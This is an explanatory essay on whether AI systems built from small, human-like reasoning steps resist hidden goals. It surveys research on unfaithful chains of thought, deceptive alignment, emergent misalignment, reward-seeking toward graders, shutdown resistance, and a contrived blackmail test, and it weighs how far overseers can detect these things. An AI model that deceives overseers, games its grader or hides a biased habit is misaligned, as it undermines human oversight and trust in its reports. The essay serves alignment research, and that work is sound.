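### A memory span of 256 digits

Other critics tested whether Centaur shares people's limits. Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news story from Science, describes tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. The researchers could also prompt it to give response times of one millisecond, far too short for a person to see anything and press a key.

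Centaur had been trained on human performance in a digit-span task, in which people repeat back lists of digits. But it could learn from these data only how people handle lists of the lengths they were given. It was still built on Llama, whose attention could reach every digit in the prompt. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur has nothing like the human limit of three or four items in working memory, and that its memories don't decay or interfere with one another.

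The one-millisecond result presumably concerns the response time that Centaur attributes to a participant, not how fast Centaur itself runs, so a slower computer would give the same answer. Like the digit result, it shows that Centaur had learned to predict people under ordinary conditions without acquiring the limits that make people behave as they do.

A model can match people closely on every task in a test set and still far exceed them on slightly longer versions of those tasks. This is a problem for a designer who wants steps with human limits, because even training a model specifically to imitate people doesn't guarantee that it will have those limits.

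Bowers compared Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently. Musslick (2025) also thought Centaur was not yet a reliable simulator of participants, but pointed out that a simulator doesn't need to work by the same mechanism as the thing it simulates. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins physically fold. A Centaur that predicted people well enough would be useful for planning psychology experiments, whatever happened inside it. Conjecture asked for more when it proposed machines that are good at chess for the same reasons people are.

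### From an opaque model to a readable rule

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find an explicit account of how people decide, which is closer to what Conjecture wanted. In the experiment they chose, people picked one of two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each product positively. The experts' accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%.

The researchers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and asked it to explain people's choices. It suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the best expert. The researchers turned this rule into a formula, which predicted the choices better than the three strategies considered in the original study but much worse than Centaur.

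The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule didn't. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. This fitted the data as well as Centaur did, scoring 71.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the earlier rule.

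Anyone can read the resulting formula and work out what it will predict. It contains no facts about the world, and it gives the same predictions at any speed. A designer could use it as a step in a larger system without Centaur. But the task was very simple, and the experiment had fewer than a hundred participants. It is uncertain whether the method would work for something like judging whether a medical trial is trustworthy, where people consider many more factors and may be unable to name them.

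### How long people and models think

The experiments so far mostly concern choices or predictions that a model makes in one forward pass. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, and researchers can compare its length with the time a person takes. De Varda and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for several kinds of reasoning task in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. Within a task, problems that took people longer generally led the model to write more tokens. Kinds of task that took people longer also led to longer chains of thought.

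The similarity is in how much reasoning different problems take relative to one another. Suppose three puzzles take a person 10, 30 and 90 seconds, and a model writes 100, 300 and 900 tokens. The correlation is perfect. It stays perfect if the model writes 1, 3 and 9 tokens, or if a new chip lets it write a hundred times as fast. A model that went through human-like steps faster would produce such a correlation, but so would one that compressed all its reasoning by the same factor. The correlation therefore can't show whether a model's steps are the same size as a person's.

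Another problem is that difficulty affects very different methods in similar ways. Sorting a thousand names takes longer than sorting ten, whether a clerk does it with index cards or a computer runs a sorting program. The clerk's and the computer's times would correlate strongly across lists of different lengths, but we would learn little from this about whether they sort the same way.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to limit superficial cues to how much a model should write by using problems that ask for the best explanation of some observations. The difficulty of these problems is harder to judge from their form. In three models, the length of reasoning still matched human effort to some extent, and the models tended to make the same errors as people. The match improved when the models could explore several lines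 of reasoning. Shared errors are better evidence of a similar process than shared difficulty, because there are usually many ways to be wrong.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, confirmed that people and five reasoning models all take longer over harder problems. But on any given problem, the models wrote more when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time when they got it wrong. As the title suggests, people often fail because they give up, while models keep going without finding the answer.

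This difference is in what makes models and people stop reasoning, and it doesn't depend on the models' knowledge or speed. It could help someone supervising a model, because an unusually long chain of thought on a familiar kind of problem would be a reason to check the answer. With a human colleague, the supervisor might be more suspicious of an unusually quick answer.

Many reasoning models have a setting for how much effort to spend. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that this setting made no difference to how well the length of a model's reasoning matched the time people took. The experiment covered only two models, both from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The paper also notes that token count is a crude measure of effort, since a model may do more computation in its layers for some tokens than for others.

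De Varda's team has published replies to three sets of critics. In one, they argue that the length of a chain of thought can explain how much effort people need even if the chain is not an accurate account of the model's reasoning. That is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but a supervisor reads the chain of thought mainly to learn why the model gave its answer, and for that purpose it has to be accurate.

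### What people and models write while they work

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what models' chains of thought contain. They drew on cognitive science research to list 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result, going back after a mistake and noticing what one doesn't know. They then marked where each element appeared in about 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models and in 54 recordings of people thinking aloud while solving problems.

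The models relied heavily on *forward chaining*, which means working step by step from the known facts towards an answer. People did more abstract thinking about what kind of problem they faced. In the iron example, a model reasoning forward would note what each study found. A person might first ask what evidence would justify taking iron, and then look only for studies that could provide it.

Models also used a narrower range of methods on open-ended problems, such as dilemmas or diagnosing a fault with several possible causes, though these were the problems where a wider range was associated with more success. Kargupta and colleagues then wrote prompts instructing models to follow the patterns found in successful reasoning. For a diagnosis, they might instruct the model to choose an approach, then consider what general factors could be involved, and only then look for causes. These prompts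 raised performance by up to 66.7% on the harder, open-ended problems.

So the models could reason in ways they didn't normally use, without any added knowledge or change in speed. Some of the difference from people lies in habits that a designer can change with a prompt.

The study had only 54 human recordings, about one for every 3,500 pieces of model reasoning, which is few for a comparison across so many kinds of problem. People who think aloud also leave things out, especially when a thought comes too quickly to put into words. A model's chain of thought is incomplete too, because much of the computation happens in the model's layers between one token and the next. The study therefore compares two kinds of report about reasoning, and either could differ from the reasoning itself.

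### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. To make the network easier to interpret, the researchers built an approximate copy in which many components respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9. They traced how these components affected one another as the copy produced an answer, then tested some of the connections by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

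One experiment examined how a model added 36 and 59. Most people learn at school to add the ones first, which gives 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The model instead used two paths at once. One path estimated the total at around 92. The other used only the last digits, relying on what was in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

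The model needs both the estimate and the last digit to get the exact answer. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for instance, and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95. This method lets the model add the numbers without having to carry a 1.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. This is probably because it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add by being trained to predict the right number. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match the method it used.

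The result is about a single forward pass, so it doesn't show that all written reasoning is misleading. The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce it. But if a model writes out the ones column before the tens column, the later tokens can depend on what it has written. The tracing method also has serious limits, because the copy only approximates the real network, and the researchers said they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

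People give inaccurate explanations too. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Like the model, some people add in their heads by estimating the total and checking the last digit. The model's method is unusual mainly because the model describes a different one, and because it does both parts at the same time.

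The sum requires only a schoolchild's knowledge, and an adult can do it in a few seconds. Taking away a model's superhuman knowledge or slowing it down would not make it carry the 1. The parallel paths save serial steps, so this is a small case of compression, even though the task is so short.

A designer who wanted the model to add numbers the way people learn at school could give it one column at a time and pass the carried digit to the next call. A reviewer could then check each digit. Within each call, the model would probably still recall that 6 + 9 = 15, as most adults do.

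## Whether a knowledgeable, fast step leaves room for an unwanted goal

A reasoning step can be harmless even if it works very differently from a person's. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in an odd way, but the method serves no purpose beyond getting the sum right. Safety depends on whether a step's knowledge or speed leaves room for a goal that its designer didn't intend.

Conjecture and Ought both thought that small, understandable steps would leave little room for one. Neither wrote the argument out in full, but it seems to need three premises:

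1. Pursuing a hidden goal takes deliberation, because the system has to work out what would serve the goal and how to keep people from noticing.
2. A short step leaves little room for deliberation.
3. People can read whatever one step passes to the next, so a plan can't continue unseen from step to step.

If these are all true, a system of short steps can't pursue a hidden goal for long, even if training happened to produce one.

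*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes how training could give a network an unwanted goal. The trained network may itself search, comparing possible actions and choosing the one that does best by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. If its standard isn't the intended one, the result is inner misalignment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, recalls an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

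Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a network that behaves well during training so that training won't change its goal. Such a network would need a goal that reaches beyond the current training example, an understanding that bad scores lead to changes, and an expectation that training will end. Working all that out afresh in every call would take a lot of reasoning, so short steps look promising.

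### Goals that need no planning

The agent in the coin game didn't need to plan anything. It also didn't need to hide its goal, because running right and seeking the coin looked the same on every training level.

The same could happen in the iron review. Suppose the screening model has come to favour studies that report a benefit. It receives 40 sound trials, half of which found a benefit. It accepts all 20 of those but rejects five of the others, each time citing the sample size or the number of dropouts. Nearly every trial has some such fault, so each rejection looks defensible. The next step summarises 20 trials that found a benefit and 15 that didn't.

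The calls all had the same bias because they ran on the same weights. None of them planned this result or passed a plan to another. A reviewer could find the bias by comparing rejection rates for the two groups, but not by reading one rejection at a time. Even the comparison might not convince her, because chance alone would put all five rejections in one group about once in twenty reviews.

Stored knowledge can replace deliberation more generally. Just as the specialist in random walks doesn't have to derive the figure of 34%, a model doesn't have to work out what it already learned in training, which could include ways of deceiving people. The training text contains novels about con artists, reports of fraud trials and research papers on how an AI might mislead its developers. A person of ordinary honesty might need some time to think of a tactic that a model could simply recall. The text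 also explains how developers train models, which Hubinger and colleagues thought a deceptive network would need to understand.

But a recalled tactic works only in situations like the ones it came from. If the reviewer started removing the results from each study before the model screened it, a habit of rejecting studies with unwelcome results would have nothing to respond to. A system that could deliberate might guess the results from the title or the trial's funder, but a very short call leaves little room for that, because a model can connect only a few recalled facts in a single forward pass. So short steps should make it hard for a system to adapt its pursuit of a hidden goal to new obstacles, but they do much less to rule out a fixed habit that serves the goal.

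### More chances at higher speed

Running a system faster without changing its steps does not change whether it has a goal or what that goal is.

Speed affects how soon a rare behaviour appears. If a model acts on an unwanted disposition once in 100,000 calls, a system that makes 100 calls a day will do so about once in three years, and one that makes 100,000 calls a day will do so about once a day. The same speed lets developers run a million test calls before release, which should produce about ten examples if the tests resemble real use.

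Compression is riskier because developers usually have to train the model further to get the same work out of fewer steps, and that training can change the model in ways unrelated to the task.

### Insecure code and old bird names

In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model open questions about other subjects. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as praising tyrants or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause it. It seems to have mattered that the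 assistant was giving bad code to people who hadn't asked for it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI when they trained models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is only a number and gives the model far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something already in the model.

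Other teams have reported quite different rates. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports misaligned answers 12.6% of the time from a 14-billion-parameter model, 10% from an 8-billion-parameter model and 6% from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 40.7% for the same Llama model after it was trained on risky financial advice. The studies used different questions and different ways of judging the answers, so it's hard to know how much of the gap comes from the training data.

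Not every kind of flawed training produces the effect. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people instead of by models, broad misalignment appeared only in models that were slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned either, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

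In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported odder results from training on harmless facts in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model to give old names for bird species, taken from a nineteenth-century book. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in that century, and mentioned the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 biographical details that fitted Adolf Hitler. None was harmful or identified him by itself, so someone checking them one by one would have found nothing to object to. The model put them together, much as another model had done with the clues about the coded city, and took on his character and views.

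These results depend on knowledge outside the task, since a model that knew only birds couldn't have mentioned the telegraph. But they may not depend on knowing more than a person does. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used an automated search to find 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. They ran the search on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which could store 3.4 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. That is within the range of the estimates for human memory given earlier. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the largest model had the lowest rate of misalignment, although three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

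The knowledge involved seems fairly ordinary. Most schoolchildren know what a villain is like, and many know that people once sent telegrams. Narrow training might therefore still change a model's behaviour broadly even if a designer cut the model's knowledge down to a person's level.

### Whether the characters are human

The *persona selection model*, a theory that Anthropic published in 2026, gives a more reassuring explanation of these experiments. A language model first learns to continue text by every kind of writer, so it learns to imitate many kinds of people. According to the theory, further training mostly settles which character the model plays. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes the theory as treating training as a question about what sort of assistant would give the responses the model is trained on. An assistant that slips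 security flaws into people's code is probably malicious, so a model trained to do this plays a malicious character in other conversations too.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They split the model's internal activity into about two million components and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The most influential one, which they called a "toxic persona", was strongly active on the words of morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some of the reasoning models even wrote in their chains of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" persona. After the training on insecure code, 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

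Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training can partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards. We would expect this if the training brings out characters the model had already learned.

If this account is right, the unwanted goals are human ones. People have long experience of dishonest advisers and know roughly what to look for. That would suit Conjecture, which wanted systems that fail in familiar ways.

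But even if the characters are human, a model doesn't switch between them the way a person would. A birdwatcher who learned a few hundred old bird names would still know what year it was, whereas a model trained on those names can start answering as if it lived in the past. So experience with people is a poor guide to which training will change a model's character.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how deep the change goes. They trained simple classifiers, called *truth probes*, to tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal vectors. On their scale, an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama to play historical figures such as Darwin moved the falsehoods those people believed only 0.05 towards true, and the model defended such claims 14% of the time when challenged. Emergent misalignment moved false statements about historical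 atrocities by 0.28, and the misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time. The probes may measure how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than anything like belief. Still, the misaligned model was not acting a part it could easily drop.

The characters may not be a fair sample of humanity either. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from six laboratories and found that they agreed on about half of the positions tested and differed from people in the same direction. The paper attributes this mainly to how developers currently build such models, and less to the features of any one model.

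Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes the more basic objection that the part of a current AI that talks to people doesn't control the part that writes code or prose. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), he compares the talking part to Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg worked for good relations with the Soviet Union and apparently believed the assurances he passed on, but he learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky bases his view on an incident involving an AI and on his own use of two models, so it's more of a hypothesis than a finding. If he's right, a designer could have a perfectly human conversation with a model and learn very little about how it will do its work.

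### Varied training and wide knowledge

Developers often give a model both wide knowledge and varied training, but the two can affect its goals differently. Wide knowledge comes mostly from the text the model learns to predict. Varied training means rewarding the model on many kinds of task. A model could learn law, chemistry and chess from the text it was trained to predict, even if developers rewarded it only for writing code.

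Reinforcement learning makes whatever leads to high scores more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader will reward and do that.

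Varied training might favor a general strategy of pleasing the grader over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 1,000 rounds of reward. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets about 100 rounds of practice if there are ten kinds, but only two if there are 500. Pleasing the grader can get all 1,000 in both cases. The essay *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model and finds that reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough.

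*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides some evidence from a real training run. Højmark and colleagues took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The paper's explanation is that following the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward.

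All four versions came from the same run, so they presumably had much the same knowledge from the text they were trained on, and more knowledge is unlikely to explain the change. The later versions had received more reinforcement learning, but not necessarily more varied reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests only part of the prediction. The result may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat it with Olmo 3, an open model, during a training course, which found no such effect.

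Knowledge may still affect which behaviours training can select. In the simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that the reward ignored became more common if it tended to go with good performance, and less common if it went with bad performance. A trait couldn't spread if none of the available actions displayed it, however useful it would have been. A model that has read about flattery, bluffing and exam cheating can produce more kinds of behaviour for reinforcement learning to select from. Wide knowledge would then be a source of possible bad habits, and varied training would help determine which of them spread.

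Ought wanted to train each step only on its own small task, which would keep the range of tasks it is rewarded on narrow. But in practice, a designer would probably start with a general model that a large company has already rewarded on many kinds of task. The step could then inherit habits from that training, however narrow its own job is.

### What an overseer would have to know

The third premise is that people can read what passes between steps. Reading it may not be enough if the step draws on knowledge that the reader lacks.

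Suppose a model, in a single call, recommends a brand of iron tablets and gives three accurate reasons. The model could also recall that the manufacturer once withdrew a contaminated batch, but its answer leaves this out. A reviewer can check every sentence in the answer and still not notice the omission.

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *Towards formalizing universality* describes what an overseer would need to avoid this. Roughly, an overseer is *universal* with respect to a computation if it knows everything the computation knows, so someone who had already heard the overseer's opinion would have no reason to change their mind on hearing the computation's. Such an overseer would know about the contaminated batch and could ask why the answer didn't mention it.

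Wide recall makes this demand much harder to meet. A reviewer might be able to learn everything another person knows about iron tablets, but she can't learn everything in the weights of Kimi K2 or tell in advance which part of it will affect an answer. Christiano's own approach was to give her help from copies of the model, which could recall the same facts. That works if she asks about contamination, but she may not think to ask. Some of what a model knows may also be hard to put into words, such as a sense, built up from thousands of reports, that a trial looks fraudulent.

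An AI can do some of this oversight better than a person. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read 64 of their datasets and predict how each would change a model's behaviour. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%, where guessing would give 50%. But someone would then have to oversee that AI too, and if it shares the weights of the model it oversees, it may also share that model's bias.

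People can't always follow one another's thinking either. A commenter on Conjecture's original proposal pointed out that someone who looked into Einstein's mind without knowing any classical mechanics would have understood nothing. People can also learn mental tricks that look like Magic to others, so copying human thinking doesn't guarantee that other people can follow it. This objection applies even to a step that uses no more than one person's knowledge.

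Patients can't follow everything their doctors know, but they can usually rely on second opinions, professional licences and records of how earlier patients fared. Some of these methods would also work for models, especially keeping records. Second opinions would work less well, because two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, unlike two doctors trained in different places.

### Avoiding the problem instead of solving it

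In December 2024, a reader asked Connor Leahy how Conjecture's approach would deal with standard alignment problems, such as whether a system's goals stay the same as it changes. Leahy answered that he hoped to make these problems irrelevant rather than solve them. He wrote that if builders can't be sure a system will behave properly, "you can simply choose not to build it". They could instead build something they understood and improve it gradually.

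Leahy also doubted that "goals" would remain a useful idea. He argued that psychology might be the best way to predict an organism if we couldn't understand its cells, but that someone who could build an organism from scratch wouldn't need to think of it as an agent. On this view, asking whether a system's goals are stable is just a way of asking what the system will do.

The reader replied that a high-level idea can leave out detail but still be roughly right, like Newton's physics, or it can be confused from the start, like the theory of the four humours. The reader thought the idea of a goal was like Newton's physics.

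Leahy's view works well for the biased screening model. Knowing that the model rejects a quarter of the trials that found no benefit is enough to correct the fault, and calling this a goal adds little. The view works less well for a system that keeps finding new ways around each correction, because to predict what it will do next, one would want to know what it is trying to achieve.

The reader also thought the line between systems people can and can't understand shouldn't be left to governments, because it was too vague and the rewards for crossing it were too large. Leahy accepted that choosing systems nobody understands was a political matter, and said technical work couldn't settle it.

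His answer also depends on being able to predict what training will do. He wrote that Conjecture aimed to teach a model a set of facts or instructions and know how it would generalise from them. He wanted to avoid surprises such as a model learning human psychology from programmers' comments in code. The experiments with insecure code and bird names produced surprises of this kind, and companies have encountered them too. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset meant to teach business skills, and discovered after release that the dataset had made the model less honest.

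Removing bad training examples doesn't reliably remove an unwanted habit. Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini that sometimes confused dates and, in a contrived test, resorted to blackmail. Both habits came largely from the model that had written the training answers. Having a different model write the answers to some small sets of prompts removed the habits, but deleting those prompts did not.

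Prediction is more successful once researchers know which behaviour to look for. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe answers on one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe answers on others. The two rates followed the approximate relationship

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

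Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. For each pair of subjects, similar values of α and β fitted most of the models. Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved a model along the line, so the bad behaviour usually spread less only when the model had learned it less well.

The slope did depend on which layers they trained. From medical advice to home repairs, β was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 36% of the time with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. For flattery, the other behaviour they studied, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

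A designer could use such a line to estimate how far a known fault in one step would spread to other work. But someone first has to suspect the fault and measure it, and nobody reading a list of old bird names would think to test whether the model could still correctly state the current century.

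## Building models that know less or do less in each step

Developers might catch a surprise like the one with the bird names if they taught a model one piece of knowledge at a time and checked what it had learned from each. If it had learned something they didn't want, they could return to the previous version. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, called this approach "deliberate teaching" and proposed that Conjecture, which they had helped to found, should use it.

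In the iron review, for example, developers might teach the screening model that people in diet trials usually can't be kept from knowing which diet they are eating. They would then check that the model still flagged pill trials in which people were told which pill they were taking. If the model had become lenient about both kinds of trial, they would undo the training and try another way of teaching the same fact.

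### Patterns before facts

Deliberate teaching is harder with an existing model, because nobody knows everything already in its weights. Leahy and Alfour therefore imagined an *Empty Language Model*, which would first learn patterns without facts. Developers would then add only the facts its work required. They would record what information went in (*provenance*, in the roadmap's terms) and what the model generalised from it (*cognitive provenance*). For the bird names, provenance would be the list of names, and cognitive provenance would include the model's shift to the nineteenth century.

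It isn't clear how cleanly general patterns can be separated from individual facts. The roadmap compares the task to splitting a signal into low frequencies, which stand for the patterns, and high frequencies, which stand for the facts. Much useful knowledge lies somewhere between. For example, people absorb iron poorly when they have too little stomach acid. To someone reviewing trials this is a fact, but it is also a generalisation about many patients. A model trained without any knowledge of this kind might not learn much about how causes work.

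Deliberately teaching a model could also make its steps less like a person's. One reason Leahy and Alfour gave for teaching a model directly was that some automations should be quick and not go through "the equivalent of 17 post-its". A model that does in one call what used to take seventeen notes has compressed its reasoning, which leaves a reviewer fewer places to check it, even if developers know exactly which facts the model was taught.

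Conjecture decided that a true Empty Language Model was too expensive and worked on fine-tuning existing models instead. The reader who had questioned Leahy about alignment also asked why building one would cost so much, since the main obstacle seemed to be a lack of theory. Leahy answered that he couldn't afford the computers or the extra research team, and that he needed to encounter problems in experiments before theory would help. The reader thought a PhD student with two graphics chips might make progress. Another commenter reported almost erasing information about who Michael Jordan was from a two-billion-parameter model.

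Conjecture apparently never trained an Empty Language Model. The roadmap reported significant progress on the fine-tuning work but gave no results. The company also sought business partners for a programming platform. The product page, *Tactics*, promised customers that they could "review every step of the process". In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, he said the company ended after turning towards products.

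### Moving facts out of the weights

Researchers at Cornell University have tried something close to the second half of Conjecture's idea. A *Limited Memory Language Model* learns during training to look facts up instead of storing them. In the first version, by Linxi Zhao and colleagues, the model writes a short query such as "Burkina Faso, capital", and a database returns "Ouagadougou". Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the written query with a vector. They built their model in five steps:

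1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marks the facts in a small set of documents and writes a question for each. In "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou", it might mark the last word and ask what the capital of Burkina Faso is.
2. Two smaller models learn from these examples and annotate the rest of the training text.
3. The main model trains on the annotated text. It learns to produce a marker wherever a fact should begin, but nothing rewards it for predicting the fact itself.
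4. During the same training, it learns to make its internal vector at each marker similar to the vector for the matching question and different from the vectors for other questions.
5. The finished model reads the text again, and a program saves each fact under the vector at its marker.

When the model later produces a marker, the program finds the saved vector closest to the current one and inserts the fact stored there. The model then continues writing.

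Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which here is

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) + 0.25 × C

In Co-LMLM, the sum covers only the tokens outside the marked facts, so it includes "Ouagadougou" only if the annotators fail to mark it. An ordinary model's sum covers every token. C measures how badly the vectors match their questions.

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 360 million parameters on about 90 billion tokens of web text and compared them. The store held 240 million facts from Wikipedia.

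| Model | General trivia (TriviaQA) | Little-known subjects (PopQA) | Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | Completing factual statements (T-REx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with the store switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |

On the hard factual questions, this tiny model did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the test is meant to measure what a model recalls from its weights, and the tiny model could look things up.

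The last row of the table is more relevant to human-sized steps. Co-LMLM loses most of its advantage without the store, which shows that it relies on lookups. But judging how much knowledge has been removed from its weights requires comparing Co-LMLM without the store to the ordinary model. On little-known subjects the two score almost the same, because a model this small recalls few such facts anyway. The general trivia and the factual statements are better evidence, since Co-LMLM scores well below the ordinary model on both. It can still complete a third of the statements, and although some may be easy to guess from the wording, its weights clearly still hold some knowledge.

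At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 360 million parameters could hold 720 million bits, which is less than Landauer's estimate for a person. So the experiment didn't test the method on a model that could hold a thousand times as much as a person, the kind of model a designer would need it for. Feldman and colleagues describe their experiments as modest in scale.

Like a library user, Co-LMLM also has trouble selecting what to look up. When the researchers forced it to consult the store before answering, its scores rose by up to 9.3 points. Most of its remaining errors on little-known subjects came from retrieving the wrong entry.

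A reviewer can read the retrieved fact and see which document it came from, but can't read the query, because it is a vector. Zhao's version let the reviewer read both the query and the fact, but it scored 5.6 on the hard factual questions, while a comparable Co-LMLM scored 21.2. Part of that gap arose because Zhao's database could hold only facts of the form "subject, relation, object". However, a version that wrote its queries as ordinary questions also did worse than the vector version, so some of the improvement seems to have come from giving up readable queries.

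### Strong at mathematics after little reading

A model may not need wide knowledge to reason well. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 40 billion different tokens, or about 30 billion words. That is 14 lifetimes of reading, compared with 5,300 lifetimes for Kimi K2. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store about twice as much as Landauer estimated a person remembers. By both measures, it is much closer to human scale than commercial models are.

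HRM-Text scored 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 48.0% for Llama 3.2, which has three billion parameters, and 40.0% for Olmo 3, which has seven billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many school and university subjects, HRM-Text scored 60.7% and Olmo 3 65.8%. The small model did relatively better on questions that required reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that future systems could combine a compact reasoning model with a separate store of facts, though they have not built such a system.

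The text in those 14 lifetimes was unusual, though. It consisted entirely of instructions and answers, including millions of mathematics exercises and encyclopaedia articles that a model had rewritten. An ordinary transformer trained with the same method and about the same amount of computing reached 48.4% on MATH, so the choice of text and the training method seem to explain more of the result than the new design does. The researchers checked for overlap between the test questions and the training text, and found no sign that it had raised the mathematics scores.

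HRM-Text is also worse than an ordinary model in one respect that matters to a reviewer. It consists of two modules of 16 layers each, and for every token it runs through two cycles of three passes through the fast module and one through the slow module. That makes

2 × (3 + 1) × 16 = 128

layers in a row, about twice as many as in Kimi K2. Wang and colleagues also deleted long chains of thought from the training text because they wanted the model to reason internally. It may know little more than a person could, but it can do more unseen work between one word and the next.

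Training HRM-Text took 46 hours on 16 graphics chips and cost about $1,500. On two chips it would take about 15 days, so the reader who had recommended a PhD student was at least right that useful experiments of this kind can be cheap. HRM-Text isn't an Empty Language Model, because its training mixed facts and patterns together and nobody recorded what each fact taught it. Someone could now afford to try building an Empty Language Model at the same scale.

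### Leaving things out of the training text

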